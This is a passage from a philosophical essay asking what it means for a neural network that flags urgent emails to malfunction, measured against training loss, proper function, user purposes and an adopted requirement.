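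The training loss depends on labels chosen by staff, although it seems more objective because the company can calculate it for any labelled email. Suppose the network gives one of the five emails a 10 per cent chance of being urgent. With the usual loss for choosing between labels, the loss is −ln 0.1 ≈ 2.30 if the label is "urgent" and −ln 0.9 ≈ 0.11 if the label is "not urgent", so the label determines whether the output looks like a serious error. If nobody labelled emails about deadlines that had passed, the training loss does not cover them. The loss is also a matter of degree, so the company would have to decide how much loss amounts to a malfunction.

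One could adapt Millikan's idea of a proper function to training. Training strengthened the circuit because it lowered the loss, so perhaps its function is whatever it did that lowered the loss. The circuit could then malfunction even if no one knew it existed. To apply the idea, researchers would need to know which training emails shaped the circuit. If those emails included many with deadlines that had passed, all labelled "not urgent", the circuit is performing its function on the five test emails. But if the staff had mislabelled them, the circuit would have acquired the function of repeating their mistake. Such a function explains why the circuit exists, but it gives the company no reason to want the circuit to keep behaving that way.

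A user's purpose gives someone a reason to care about the network's outputs, but it is not by itself a standard of malfunction, because purposes are too easy to acquire. A scheduling team that wants to know which deadlines it can still meet would be happy with all five outputs, while a complaints team would want the network to mark those emails. The two teams can disagree without either being mistaken about the network. If a third team tries and fails to detect sarcasm with the network, it has chosen the wrong tool, and the network has not malfunctioned. The complaints team has a stronger case if the company offered it the network for finding customers who need help, because the company then accepted that purpose as a requirement.

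A written rule, a set of labels and a team's needs are all standards for which emails the network marks, and none of them covers the circuit. A network that breaks one of these standards has malfunctioned relative to it, even if it followed its circuit exactly. The network can malfunction relative to the circuit only if someone adopts the circuit as a requirement, which is Turner's intentional shift. The company might do so if it had to tell customers why it had answered some of them first. Suppose the company then retrained the network until it marked all the right emails, but the network recognised the five late ones by their angry tone. Its outputs would all be correct, but it would violate the requirement to decide by deadlines.
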